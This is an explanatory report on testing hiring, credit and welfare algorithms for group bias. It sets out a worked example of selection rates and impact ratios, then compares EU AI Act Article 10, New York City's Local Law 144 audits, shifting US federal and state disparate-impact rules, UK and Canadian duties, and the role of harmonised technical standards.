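# Testing algorithmic systems for bias: representative data and the setting in which a system is used

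## What a bias test measures

A bias test checks whether an algorithmic system that scores, ranks or selects people treats some groups of them worse than others. An employer might test the software that sifts its job applications, a bank its credit score, and a welfare office the program that picks out claims for investigation. The tester runs the system on a set of people whose sex, age or ethnic origin is on record and compares the results group by group. If the tester also knows the right answer for each person, such as whether they repaid the loan or could do the job, the tester can compare the system's mistakes as well as its decisions.

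The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), written for the UK government, describes a 1988 case in which the Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination. The computer program that the school used to choose applicants for interview was biased against women and people with non-European names. The review also notes that a tester can change one part of a program's input and see whether the answer changes, which can't be done reliably with a person. If a tester submits the same application twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, any gap between the scores comes from the name, provided the program always gives the same answer to the same input.

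### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error, meaning results that are wrong on average, in one direction, for the population under study. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, describe the usual sources, including faulty labels, changes in the world since the data were collected, and training data unlike the cases the system will meet. One of their examples is a tool that learned to predict lawsuits from the courts of certain jurisdictions and does badly in others. This kind of error does not necessarily harm any particular group.

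Bias can also mean a difference between groups, which is what a test measures directly. The International Organization for Standardization, as quoted by Emory and Grossman, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Under this definition, a difference can count as bias without being a mistake or morally wrong.

In law, "bias" usually means unlawful discrimination, which involves a protected characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. Unfairness is broader. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lists accent, hairstyle, education and socio-economic status as traits on which a system can treat people unfairly without necessarily breaking discrimination law, unless the trait is connected with a protected one.

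These meanings only partly overlap. Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is also statistical bias, which seems too strong. An employer who sets a minimum height and measures every applicant perfectly makes no statistical error, but still turns away far more women than men, and may well break the law if the job does not require height. They also describe a harmless sense of the word, meaning a system's tendency to produce the output its makers want, as when autocorrect changes "teh" to "the". A screening tool must be biased in this sense, towards people who can do the job, to be useful.

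### Direct and indirect discrimination

European and American law both distinguish two forms of discrimination, in roughly the same way. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably, on grounds of that origin, than another in a comparable situation. The other person can be hypothetical, since the definition includes how someone else "would be treated". Swapping the name on an application is one way to create that hypothetical person.

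Under the same directive, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The exception is a rule that has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Better Regulation's *Article 2 Concept of discrimination* (2000) reproduces the matching definitions in Directive 2000/78/EC, which covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work.

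A postcode is the standard example of a proxy, a variable that carries information about a protected characteristic. It is not itself a protected characteristic, but it correlates with race. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation notes that an insurer might have good reasons for using postcodes. Another user might have none, and the resulting disadvantage would then be unlawful. The centre adds that as algorithms infer protected characteristics from proxies with greater certainty, some of these cases could arguably become direct discrimination. Deleting the column for ethnic origin therefore does little to prevent discrimination, and it removes information that a tester needs.

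In American law, direct discrimination is called disparate treatment and indirect discrimination is called disparate impact. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces, covers both in employment. Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer's education and test requirements. According to FindLaw's summary, the Court held that such requirements must measure a person's ability to do the specific job, and that neutral-looking policies that harm minorities more can be discriminatory even without proof of intent. Congress added the doctrine to Title VII in 1991.

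On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pushed employers towards making decisions based on race. According to the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. A claimant must prove that the practice caused the unequal outcome and name an equally effective alternative that produces smaller differences in outcome.

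The Justice Department opinion's reading of Title VII sets a harder test for claimants than the statute's wording suggests, since the statute treats a less discriminatory alternative as a separate way to win. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion does not change the statute or stop private lawsuits. Employers must now decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias, a decision that Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes as more complicated since the opinion. A test that traces a gap between groups to one component and compares alternatives would be useful evidence under either reading.

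### From a measured difference to a legal finding

A gap between groups does not by itself prove discrimination under US or EU law. Under the Council of the European Union's directive, national rules may allow claimants to establish indirect discrimination with statistical evidence. Once a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. It can do so by challenging the statistics or by justifying the practice.

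Title VII follows a similar sequence. The claimant must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparate impact. The claimant may treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, as may be the case with some software. The employer can then answer that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. The statute does not require an employer to favour a group merely because the group's share of the workforce is smaller than its share of the population.

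A Dutch case shows the burden shifting in practice. In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook in several countries, including the Netherlands. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that 90.9% of the ads for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, went to men, and 78.6% of the ads for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, went to women. A user base with more men or more women might explain one of these figures, but is unlikely to explain both.

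The figures raised a presumption of discrimination before the Dutch equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Facebook's owner, Meta, acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. In February 2025 the institute found indirect sex discrimination, a finding that depended on both the figures and Meta's failure to rebut them. The French Defender of Rights also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job ads in October 2025, and Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

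### A worked example

Suppose an employer uses a tool that reads job applications and recommends some applicants for interview. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, such as men and women or two ethnic groups. Assume for now that the tester knows which applicants are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Qualified | 500 | 60 |
| Not qualified | 500 | 140 |
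| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 48 |
| Not qualified but recommended | 100 | 28 |
| All recommended | 500 | 76 |

Nearly every bias measure for a yes-or-no decision is a fraction made from counts like these. Five are enough to start with.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of applicants who are qualified | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 60 / 200 = 30% |
| Selection rate | Share of applicants whom the tool recommends | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 76 / 200 = 38% |
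| True positive rate | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends | 400 / 500 = 80% | 48 / 60 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants whom the tool recommends | 100 / 500 = 20% | 28 / 140 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 400 / 500 = 80% | 48 / 76 = 63% |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B it is 38 / 50 = 0.76, slightly below 0.8, the threshold for possible bias under a US rule of thumb.

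An applicant from group B could point to that ratio and call the tool biased. The vendor could reply that the tool finds 80% of the qualified people in both groups and wrongly recommends 20% of the others in both. Both have done their sums correctly. The selection rate depends on the base rate as well as on how the tool handles each kind of applicant:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

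Group B's selection rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Replacing group B's base rate of 0.3 with group A's 0.5 gives 0.50, which is group A's selection rate. Arithmetically, the whole gap in selection rates comes from the different shares of qualified applicants.

The difference in precision has the same origin. Of the people the tool recommends from group B, 37% turn out to be unqualified, compared with 20% from group A. A recruiter who notices this may start to discount recommendations of people from group B, including the good ones. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation warns that bias can re-enter a decision this way, through the people who interpret an algorithm's output. When base rates differ, measures like these generally cannot all be equal across groups, so a tester has to choose among them.

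### What the table leaves open

Nobody can tell from these counts alone whether the tool is fair. The main weakness is how "qualified" is measured. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), the UK's data protection regulator, uses the "good employee" as its example of a quality that an organisation can observe only indirectly, through measures like performance reviews and sales. These measures may be less accurate for some groups than for others.

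Suppose the label came from managers' reviews, and the managers had underrated group B, so that 40 of its 140 "unqualified" applicants could in fact do the job. Suppose too that the tool recommended 8 of those 40, the same 20% rate as for the rest of the 140. Group B then has 100 qualified applicants, of whom the tool recommended 48 + 8 = 56. Its true positive rate is therefore 56% rather than 80%, while group A's is still 80%. The base rates are now equal at 50%, so the vendor's defence no longer holds. The impact ratio is still 0.76 because it does not use the label. That is an advantage, but it also means the ratio cannot distinguish a tool that misses qualified applicants from one applied to groups with different shares of qualified applicants.

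The table also leaves out people who never applied. If an advertising system showed the vacancy mainly to group A, the test would miss that exclusion because it happened before the tool was used. A group's average can also hide differences within the group. Suppose 20 of the 60 qualified applicants in group B are over fifty, and the tool recommends 10 of them and 38 of the other 40. The group's overall rate is still 80%, but the rate is 50% for the older applicants and 95% for the younger ones. The ICO cautions that fairness metrics built to compare groups by one characteristic can miss discrimination based on a combination of two.

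The effect of the tool's errors also depends on how it is used. The tool passes over 12 qualified people from group B and 100 from group A. Many of them get another chance if a recruiter reads every rejected application, but none do if the tool's decision is final. Emory and Grossman make the general point with a weighted die, which lets a gambler cheat the other players but is a fair solution when a teacher asks a class to roll sixes by any means. The ICO goes further and asks whether an organisation should process the data at all. Equal accuracy for every group does not make live facial recognition in a public space lawful if the necessary safeguards are missing.

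### The steps of a test

A sound test therefore begins well before the counting and continues after it. Testers usually follow the order below, but they often have to return to an earlier step, for instance when they find that the data don't cover a group the tool affects.

1. Establish which laws apply to the decision and which characteristics they protect.
2. Describe the setting of use, meaning the decision, the place, the population and the working practice around the tool, and the harm that a wrong answer does.
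3. Assemble a test set, data that the developers kept out of training. It should support sound conclusions about the target population, which is everyone to whom the system will be applied, and about the groups within it.
4. Obtain data on protected characteristics, or a defensible estimate of them.
5. Choose the measures, and the size of gap that will call for action, before seeing any results.
6. Run the system, compute the rates for each group and work out how much of the gap could be chance. With only 60 qualified applicants in group B, three different recommendations move its true positive rate by five percentage points.
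7. Look for the cause of any gap that remains, ask whether the organisation can justify it, and compare alternatives that would serve the same purpose with smaller differences. Then change the system, restrict it or withdraw it, and test again whatever stays in use.

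## Which laws require a test, and what they ask for

Most discrimination law forbids discriminatory results but lets the employer, bank or public body decide how to avoid them. For example, an employer does not break Title VII merely by failing to calculate its selection rates. A smaller group of rules requires a test or makes it risky to skip one. The two most detailed are a European regulation whose data rules do not apply yet and a New York City law that few employers visibly follow.

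### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include hiring software, credit-scoring systems and programs that help decide who receives public benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. *Article 10* of the Act governs the data used to develop these systems and binds the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops the system and puts it on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended and postponed the article in July 2026 but left its core duties unchanged.

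Paragraph 2 lists what a provider must address when collecting and preparing data. Point (f) requires it to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires it to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Point (f) gives special weight to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, a welfare office that investigates only the claims its program flags will find fraud only among those claims, and retraining the program on the findings will seem to confirm that it flagged the right ones. Point (d) covers the provider's assumptions about what its data measure, which in the worked example would include the assumption that a manager's review measures ability.

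Paragraph 3 requires data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may combine several data sets to meet these requirements. The paragraph gives no minimum sample size. In the worked example, group B's share of the applicants may match its share of the real applicant pool, but whether its 60 qualified applicants are enough depends on how small a difference the provider needs to detect.

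Article 10(4) requires data sets to take into account whatever is particular to the system's "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting", to the extent that its intended purpose requires. Article 10 does not explain the four adjectives. For a tool that screens CVs, they could plausibly cover the countries where applicants earned their diplomas, the kind of job, the way applicants write their CVs (many now use a chatbot), and whether the tool ranks people or rejects them. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the provider's sales material, so a provider whose brochure promises good results for any job in any member state broadens its own duty. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data from its particular setting is presumed to comply with paragraph 4.

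Some scoring systems involve no training. A welfare office might write its own table that assigns points for a change of address or a late form. If such a system falls under the Act, paragraph 6 applies the requirements of paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 only to its test data. The office has no training data to examine, but it still needs test data that represent the claimants.

Article 10 sets no numerical limit on differences between groups and does not specify how to measure them. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. In practice, each provider chooses its own pass mark, at least until the European standards now in draft offer a common method.

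Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have lighter duties. Article 26 requires them to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control them. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Since the amendment, they may refer to a data protection assessment they have already done. The new Article 4a permits deployers to process special category data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but does not require them to look for it.

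These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

The amendment also clarifies a grace period that could matter more than the delay. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The grace period gives providers a reason to launch early and change little. Software that a company retrains every few months may not stay exempt for long.

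### New York City's audit, step by step

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, as Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024). The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, specifies the calculations for the audit. The employer or employment agency that uses the tool must have it audited, even if a vendor built it.

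An employer must first decide whether its software counts as an "automated employment decision tool". It does if it produces a score, label, ranking or recommendation by a statistical or machine-learning method, and the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One needs an audit because it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a reference 30% each. The other does not, because it gives the score 30% and the interview 40%.

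The employer then hires an independent auditor. The auditor cannot be anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer may not use the tool if its latest audit is more than a year old.

The auditor sorts applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The categories, two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, come from the EEO-1, a form on which large American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. The auditor makes three separate comparisons: between the sexes, between the racial or ethnic groups, and between the 14 intersectional groups that combine the two, such as Asian women.

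For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios within each comparison. The department's rule includes a made-up example with 2,571 applicants. In the comparison by sex, the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, an impact ratio of 0.98 for women. Selection rates differ more in the intersectional comparison, as three of its 14 rows show.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
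|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Only one of the 14 groups, Native American women, has a ratio below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. To deal with such small numbers, the rule lets an auditor leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 52 people. An auditor could therefore leave out the only ratio below 0.8. The published summary would still have to give the number of applicants in the group, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding it, so a reader could work out the missing ratio.

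The department's example also contains an error of a kind that anyone can check for in a published audit. In the comparison by ethnicity, the tool selects 50% of Hispanic applicants, but in the intersectional comparison it selects 43.9% of Hispanic men and 43.2% of Hispanic women. A group's overall rate cannot be higher than the rates of both its subgroups. If the intersectional counts are right, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.84, not the printed 0.97.

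Some tools give a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate. In the department's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 64.2% for Hispanic applicants and 37.5% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.58.

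Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median is a poor test for bias when an employer interviews only the highest-scoring applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the scoring rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1. But if the top 20 scores belong to 18 men and 2 women, and the employer interviews only those 20, the impact ratio for interviews is 2/18, or 0.11.

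### Whose data the auditor may use

The audit must normally use historical data, which the rule defines as data from real use of the tool. The data may come from several employers. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

In this rule, "test data" means any data that isn't historical, such as made-up applications. An employer may rely on an audit of test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and the summary must give the reason and the source of the data. An employer about to use a tool for the first time can choose between other employers' data and test data. An employment agency with six months of its own records, too few for an audit, has the same choice, but if it uses other employers' data, it must add its own records. An employer with three years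 of records, enough for an audit, may use them alone or combine them with other employers' data, but may not use test data.

The rule does not define "statistically significant". Statisticians use the phrase to describe a difference that chance alone would rarely produce, not a data set. A large, sound data set may show no such difference between groups, while a small one may show a huge difference. The rule presumably means "large enough", which leaves the auditor to decide how large that is.

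Pooling data from several employers enlarges the sample but can hide how the tool performs at any one of them. Suppose an employer contributed 40 men and 40 women to the department's first example, and the tool selected 20 of those men and 10 of those women. The employer's own impact ratio would be 0.5, but the pooled audit on its website would still show 0.98, which would be legal.

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit, or a clearly labelled link to one, in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or ethnicity was unknown and, for every group, the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city ten business days before using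 the tool on them. It must provide instructions on how to ask for another selection process, but the rule expressly does not require it to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates the rule by describing this as a right to "opt out".

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for any step of the audit. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although the figure could help an applicant who sues under another law.

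### How Local Law 144 has worked

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs within the city's jurisdiction, and the students found audits for 14 of those, or 5%.

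The data don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. If no audit was found, the employer may not use such a tool, or may give it too little weight for the law to apply. The employer may also have hidden the audit where a student could not find it in half an hour, or had one done and decided that publishing it was too risky. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers who comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

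The same problem affects the results that employers did publish. Almost all the impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, which might mean that the tools treat groups similarly or might equally mean that employers with bad results did not publish them. Employers had good reason not to publish bad results. The fine for failing to publish is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination suit built on a published ratio could cost much more. Publishing does not protect an employer from such a suit.

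In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all, from 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law doesn't necessarily cover such software. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address, overwriting the previous one.

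Gerchick and colleagues also found that many applicants had no recorded sex or ethnicity, that reports often did not explain how the auditor had pooled the data, and that some audits used test data in questionable ways. They calculate that many of the tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold once the missing people are counted. This could happen in the department's own example, which leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or ethnicity. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the impact ratio for Black applicants would drop from 0.84 to slightly under 0.80.

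In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

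The department also relied on complaints to find violations, but very few could reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. Applicants would struggle to complain anyway, because only the employer knows how much weight the score carried. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and plans to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

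### The federal retreat in the United States

A few years ago the US government was moving towards broader testing. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, had no legal force, but it recommended that developers and users test for group disparities before and after deployment, use representative data and guard against proxies. It also recommended independent evaluation and published results. In April 2024 a group of federal agencies, including the Justice Department and the EEOC, said in a joint statement that existing civil rights law covered automated systems. They said discrimination can come from unrepresentative data and from developers not knowing the setting in which customers will use their product.

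Federal policy has since reversed. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability, as quoted in JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The EEOC then closed its investigations based on disparate impact alone, according to Allen and Timko in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on Title VII gave a constitutional argument for the same policy. The department lists aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT (college entrance exam) scores among the practices that employers may use if they generally relate to job performance, even when groups fare differently.

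The Justice Department's opinion targets the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in effect since 1978, according to Felhaber Larson's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. The four-fifths rule comes from those guidelines. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC rescinded two other documents, each nearly 40 years old, on 30 June 2026. It also reports that former EEOC leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers who rely on it. By October the EEOC had sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

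The federal government is also moving to stop collecting demographic data from employers. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reported in July that the administration wanted to end the yearly workforce reports that tens of thousands of private employers file with the EEOC. The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to end them, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

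This creates a problem for New York City. Its rule defines the groups in an audit as the categories that employers must report on the EEO-1, and it cites the 1978 guidelines to justify its calculations. The audit requirement is city law and does not depend on federal enforcement. But once no employer has to report those categories, somebody could argue that the definition refers to nothing. The city could resolve this by listing the groups in the rule itself.

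The DOJ opinion makes federal agencies unlikely to ask employers for test results. A rejected applicant's lawyer may still ask for them, because the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

### The states

Several states have meanwhile strengthened their own rules on disparate impact. New Jersey's took effect on 15 December 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), they mostly codify what the state's courts already applied, and they suggest that AI hiring tools will be a focus of enforcement. Employers must also take reasonable steps to make sure that third-party tools comply, according to The Employer Handbook's *New Jersey Doubles Down on Disparate Impact as Federal Enforcement Pulls Back*. This duty doesn't prescribe a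 calculation, but an employer would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps without test results, either supplied by the vendor or based on its own applicants.

New York State also changed its law in late 2025. A practice now has a discriminatory effect if it "actually or predictably" results in a disparate impact, as quoted by JD Supra. A test before launch that shows a large gap is evidence of a predictable effect, so an employer who sees that result and launches anyway has made the claimant's case easier. Choosing not to test to avoid such evidence would be a poor defence where the gap was easy to foresee, since the claimant can hire an expert to measure it later.

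Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A further amendment of 31 July 2026, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers criteria and methods that have a discriminatory effect, even without intent (Barnes & Thornburg, *The State of Employment Law*).

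California's Civil Rights Council regulations, in force since October 2025, do not require anti-bias testing, but they make evidence of testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. The quality, recency and scope of the test matter, as does the employer's response to the results. An old test on the wrong population would therefore help an employer little, and ignoring the findings of a good test could hurt its case.

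Allen and Timko add that some states have formally adopted the Uniform Guidelines. In those states, the four-fifths rule could remain in use after its federal withdrawal, and a vendor that sells nationwide would still have a reason to calculate impact ratios.

Colorado's 2024 AI law took a broader approach. As passed, it required companies that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to complete yearly impact assessments. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, and have repeatedly revisited it, so companies doing business in Colorado are better off consulting the current text than a summary of the 2024 version.

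### The United Kingdom and Canada

Britain has no general law that requires a bias test, but the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to live facial recognition software in a case that Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought against South Wales Police. The court held that the force had breached the duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex.

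The police breached their duty by failing to check whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the court considered understandable but not an excuse for the police. A British public authority that buys a system should therefore secure access to test results, or the right to run its own tests, before it signs the contract. Private employers and banks have no such duty to check, but they are still liable for indirect discrimination, so a test serves them mainly as a precaution and as evidence.

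Canada's clearest testing requirement also applies to government. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to test a system's data and underlying model for unintended bias before launch, and to monitor the results afterwards. Departments must also complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have imposed duties on private companies, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

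### Fixed metrics or open duties

These rules differ most in who chooses the measure and who gets to see the result.

| Rule | Who must act | Who chooses the measure | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Provider | Provider | Authorities, through the technical documentation |
| Local Law 144 | Employer or employment agency | The city | Anyone who can find the web page |
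| New Jersey and California rules | Employer | Employer | Usually a court or state agency, after a complaint |
| UK equality duty | Public authority | Public authority | Usually a court, after a challenge |
| Canadian directive | Federal department | Federal department | The public, for the impact assessment |

In this table, only New York City prescribes the metric, which lets outsiders compare and check audits. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits in one data set because every auditor had to report the same kinds of figures for the same groups. The Comptroller's staff could re-examine 32 companies' audits because the rule specifies what a summary must contain. Employers also know what kind of audit to buy, and a small firm with no statistician can read the result.

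A fixed metric also gives people a target. The hiring company pymetrics, for example, built its models to satisfy the four-fifths rule. This is good if the measure captures the harm, but much less so if it doesn't. The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool finds the qualified people in each group, and the median rule doesn't use the employer's actual cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues also warn of "discrimination-hacking", where an auditor picks the data or model version with the most flattering numbers. The list of groups can be as arbitrary as the measure. Local Law 144 covers sex and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects everyone over fifty could pass even a flawless audit.

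Supporters of open duties reply that nobody can write one formula for all these cases, because a missed cancer and an unjustified fraud investigation are different harms that call for different error rates. They add that a metric a city fixed in 2023 can't adapt when the tools change. Article 10 requires a provider to consider the particular people and place, and lets a regulator object to a test that is calculated correctly but useless in its setting. The duty can also cover any characteristic that discrimination law protects, including age and disability.

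Terms such as "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate measures" are hard to enforce because they leave room for dispute and give a regulator little to measure. A provider that chooses its own measure and threshold will tend to choose ones it can meet, and two providers' results may not be comparable. The regulator then needs staff who can judge each choice on its merits. That is harder than checking whether companies have filled in a prescribed table, which New York City's department struggled to do. The European Union delayed these duties under the AI Act partly for the same reason, since companies lacked the standards that would tell them what to do.

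New York's record is weaker evidence against fixed metrics than it may look. The law's most visible failure, the near absence of audits, comes from its scope, the one part the city left open. Employers decide whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders cannot check. The poor fit between the median and real hiring decisions is a real flaw in the metric, but the city could fix it by asking for selection rates at the employer's actual cut-off. Article 10 has no comparable record because no provider has yet had to comply with it.

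A law could require every provider or employer both to publish a small set of standard figures, including the number of people with missing data, and to justify further measures that fit the decision. A regulator could use the standard figures to decide which systems to look at first. Such a law would need a clear rule on which systems it covers and a public register of the results, and Local Law 144 has neither.

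## What technical standards add

Article 10 leaves each provider to work out what "sufficiently representative" data and "appropriate measures" against bias mean for its own product. The EU expects technical standards to supply much of the answer. A technical standard is a document in which a committee of specialists sets out an agreed way to do something, such as test a ladder or measure a pump's noise. For bias, a standard could turn the duty to examine data into a procedure: list the groups that the system will affect, count the test records for each, calculate a named measure, compare the result with a limit chosen in advance, and keep the figures. An engineer could follow this procedure without a lawyer, and an inspector could repeat it.

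### How a standard acquires legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a particular law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. The Commission reviews each draft, and the public can then comment on it through the national bodies during a "public enquiry". The national bodies then vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the text. The Commission assesses the published standard again and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

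Only that citation gives the standard legal effect. Under the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". With this "presumption of conformity", a provider can point to its use of the standard, and an authority that disagrees must show that the system falls short of the Act. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then justify its own method without the presumption.

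The presumption of conformity covers the AI Act but not discrimination law. Suppose a CV-screening tool passes every check in a cited bias standard but still rejects far more women than men at one employer. A rejected applicant can still claim indirect discrimination, and the employer must then justify the practice. The test report may help the employer, but it does not bind the court.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described its checklist for assessing standards. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. These criteria are hard to meet for bias, because the right measure depends on the decision the system is used to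 make. Letting providers pick any measure would allow arbitrary choices, but requiring the same measure for every system would make some tests irrelevant, even if they were reproducible.

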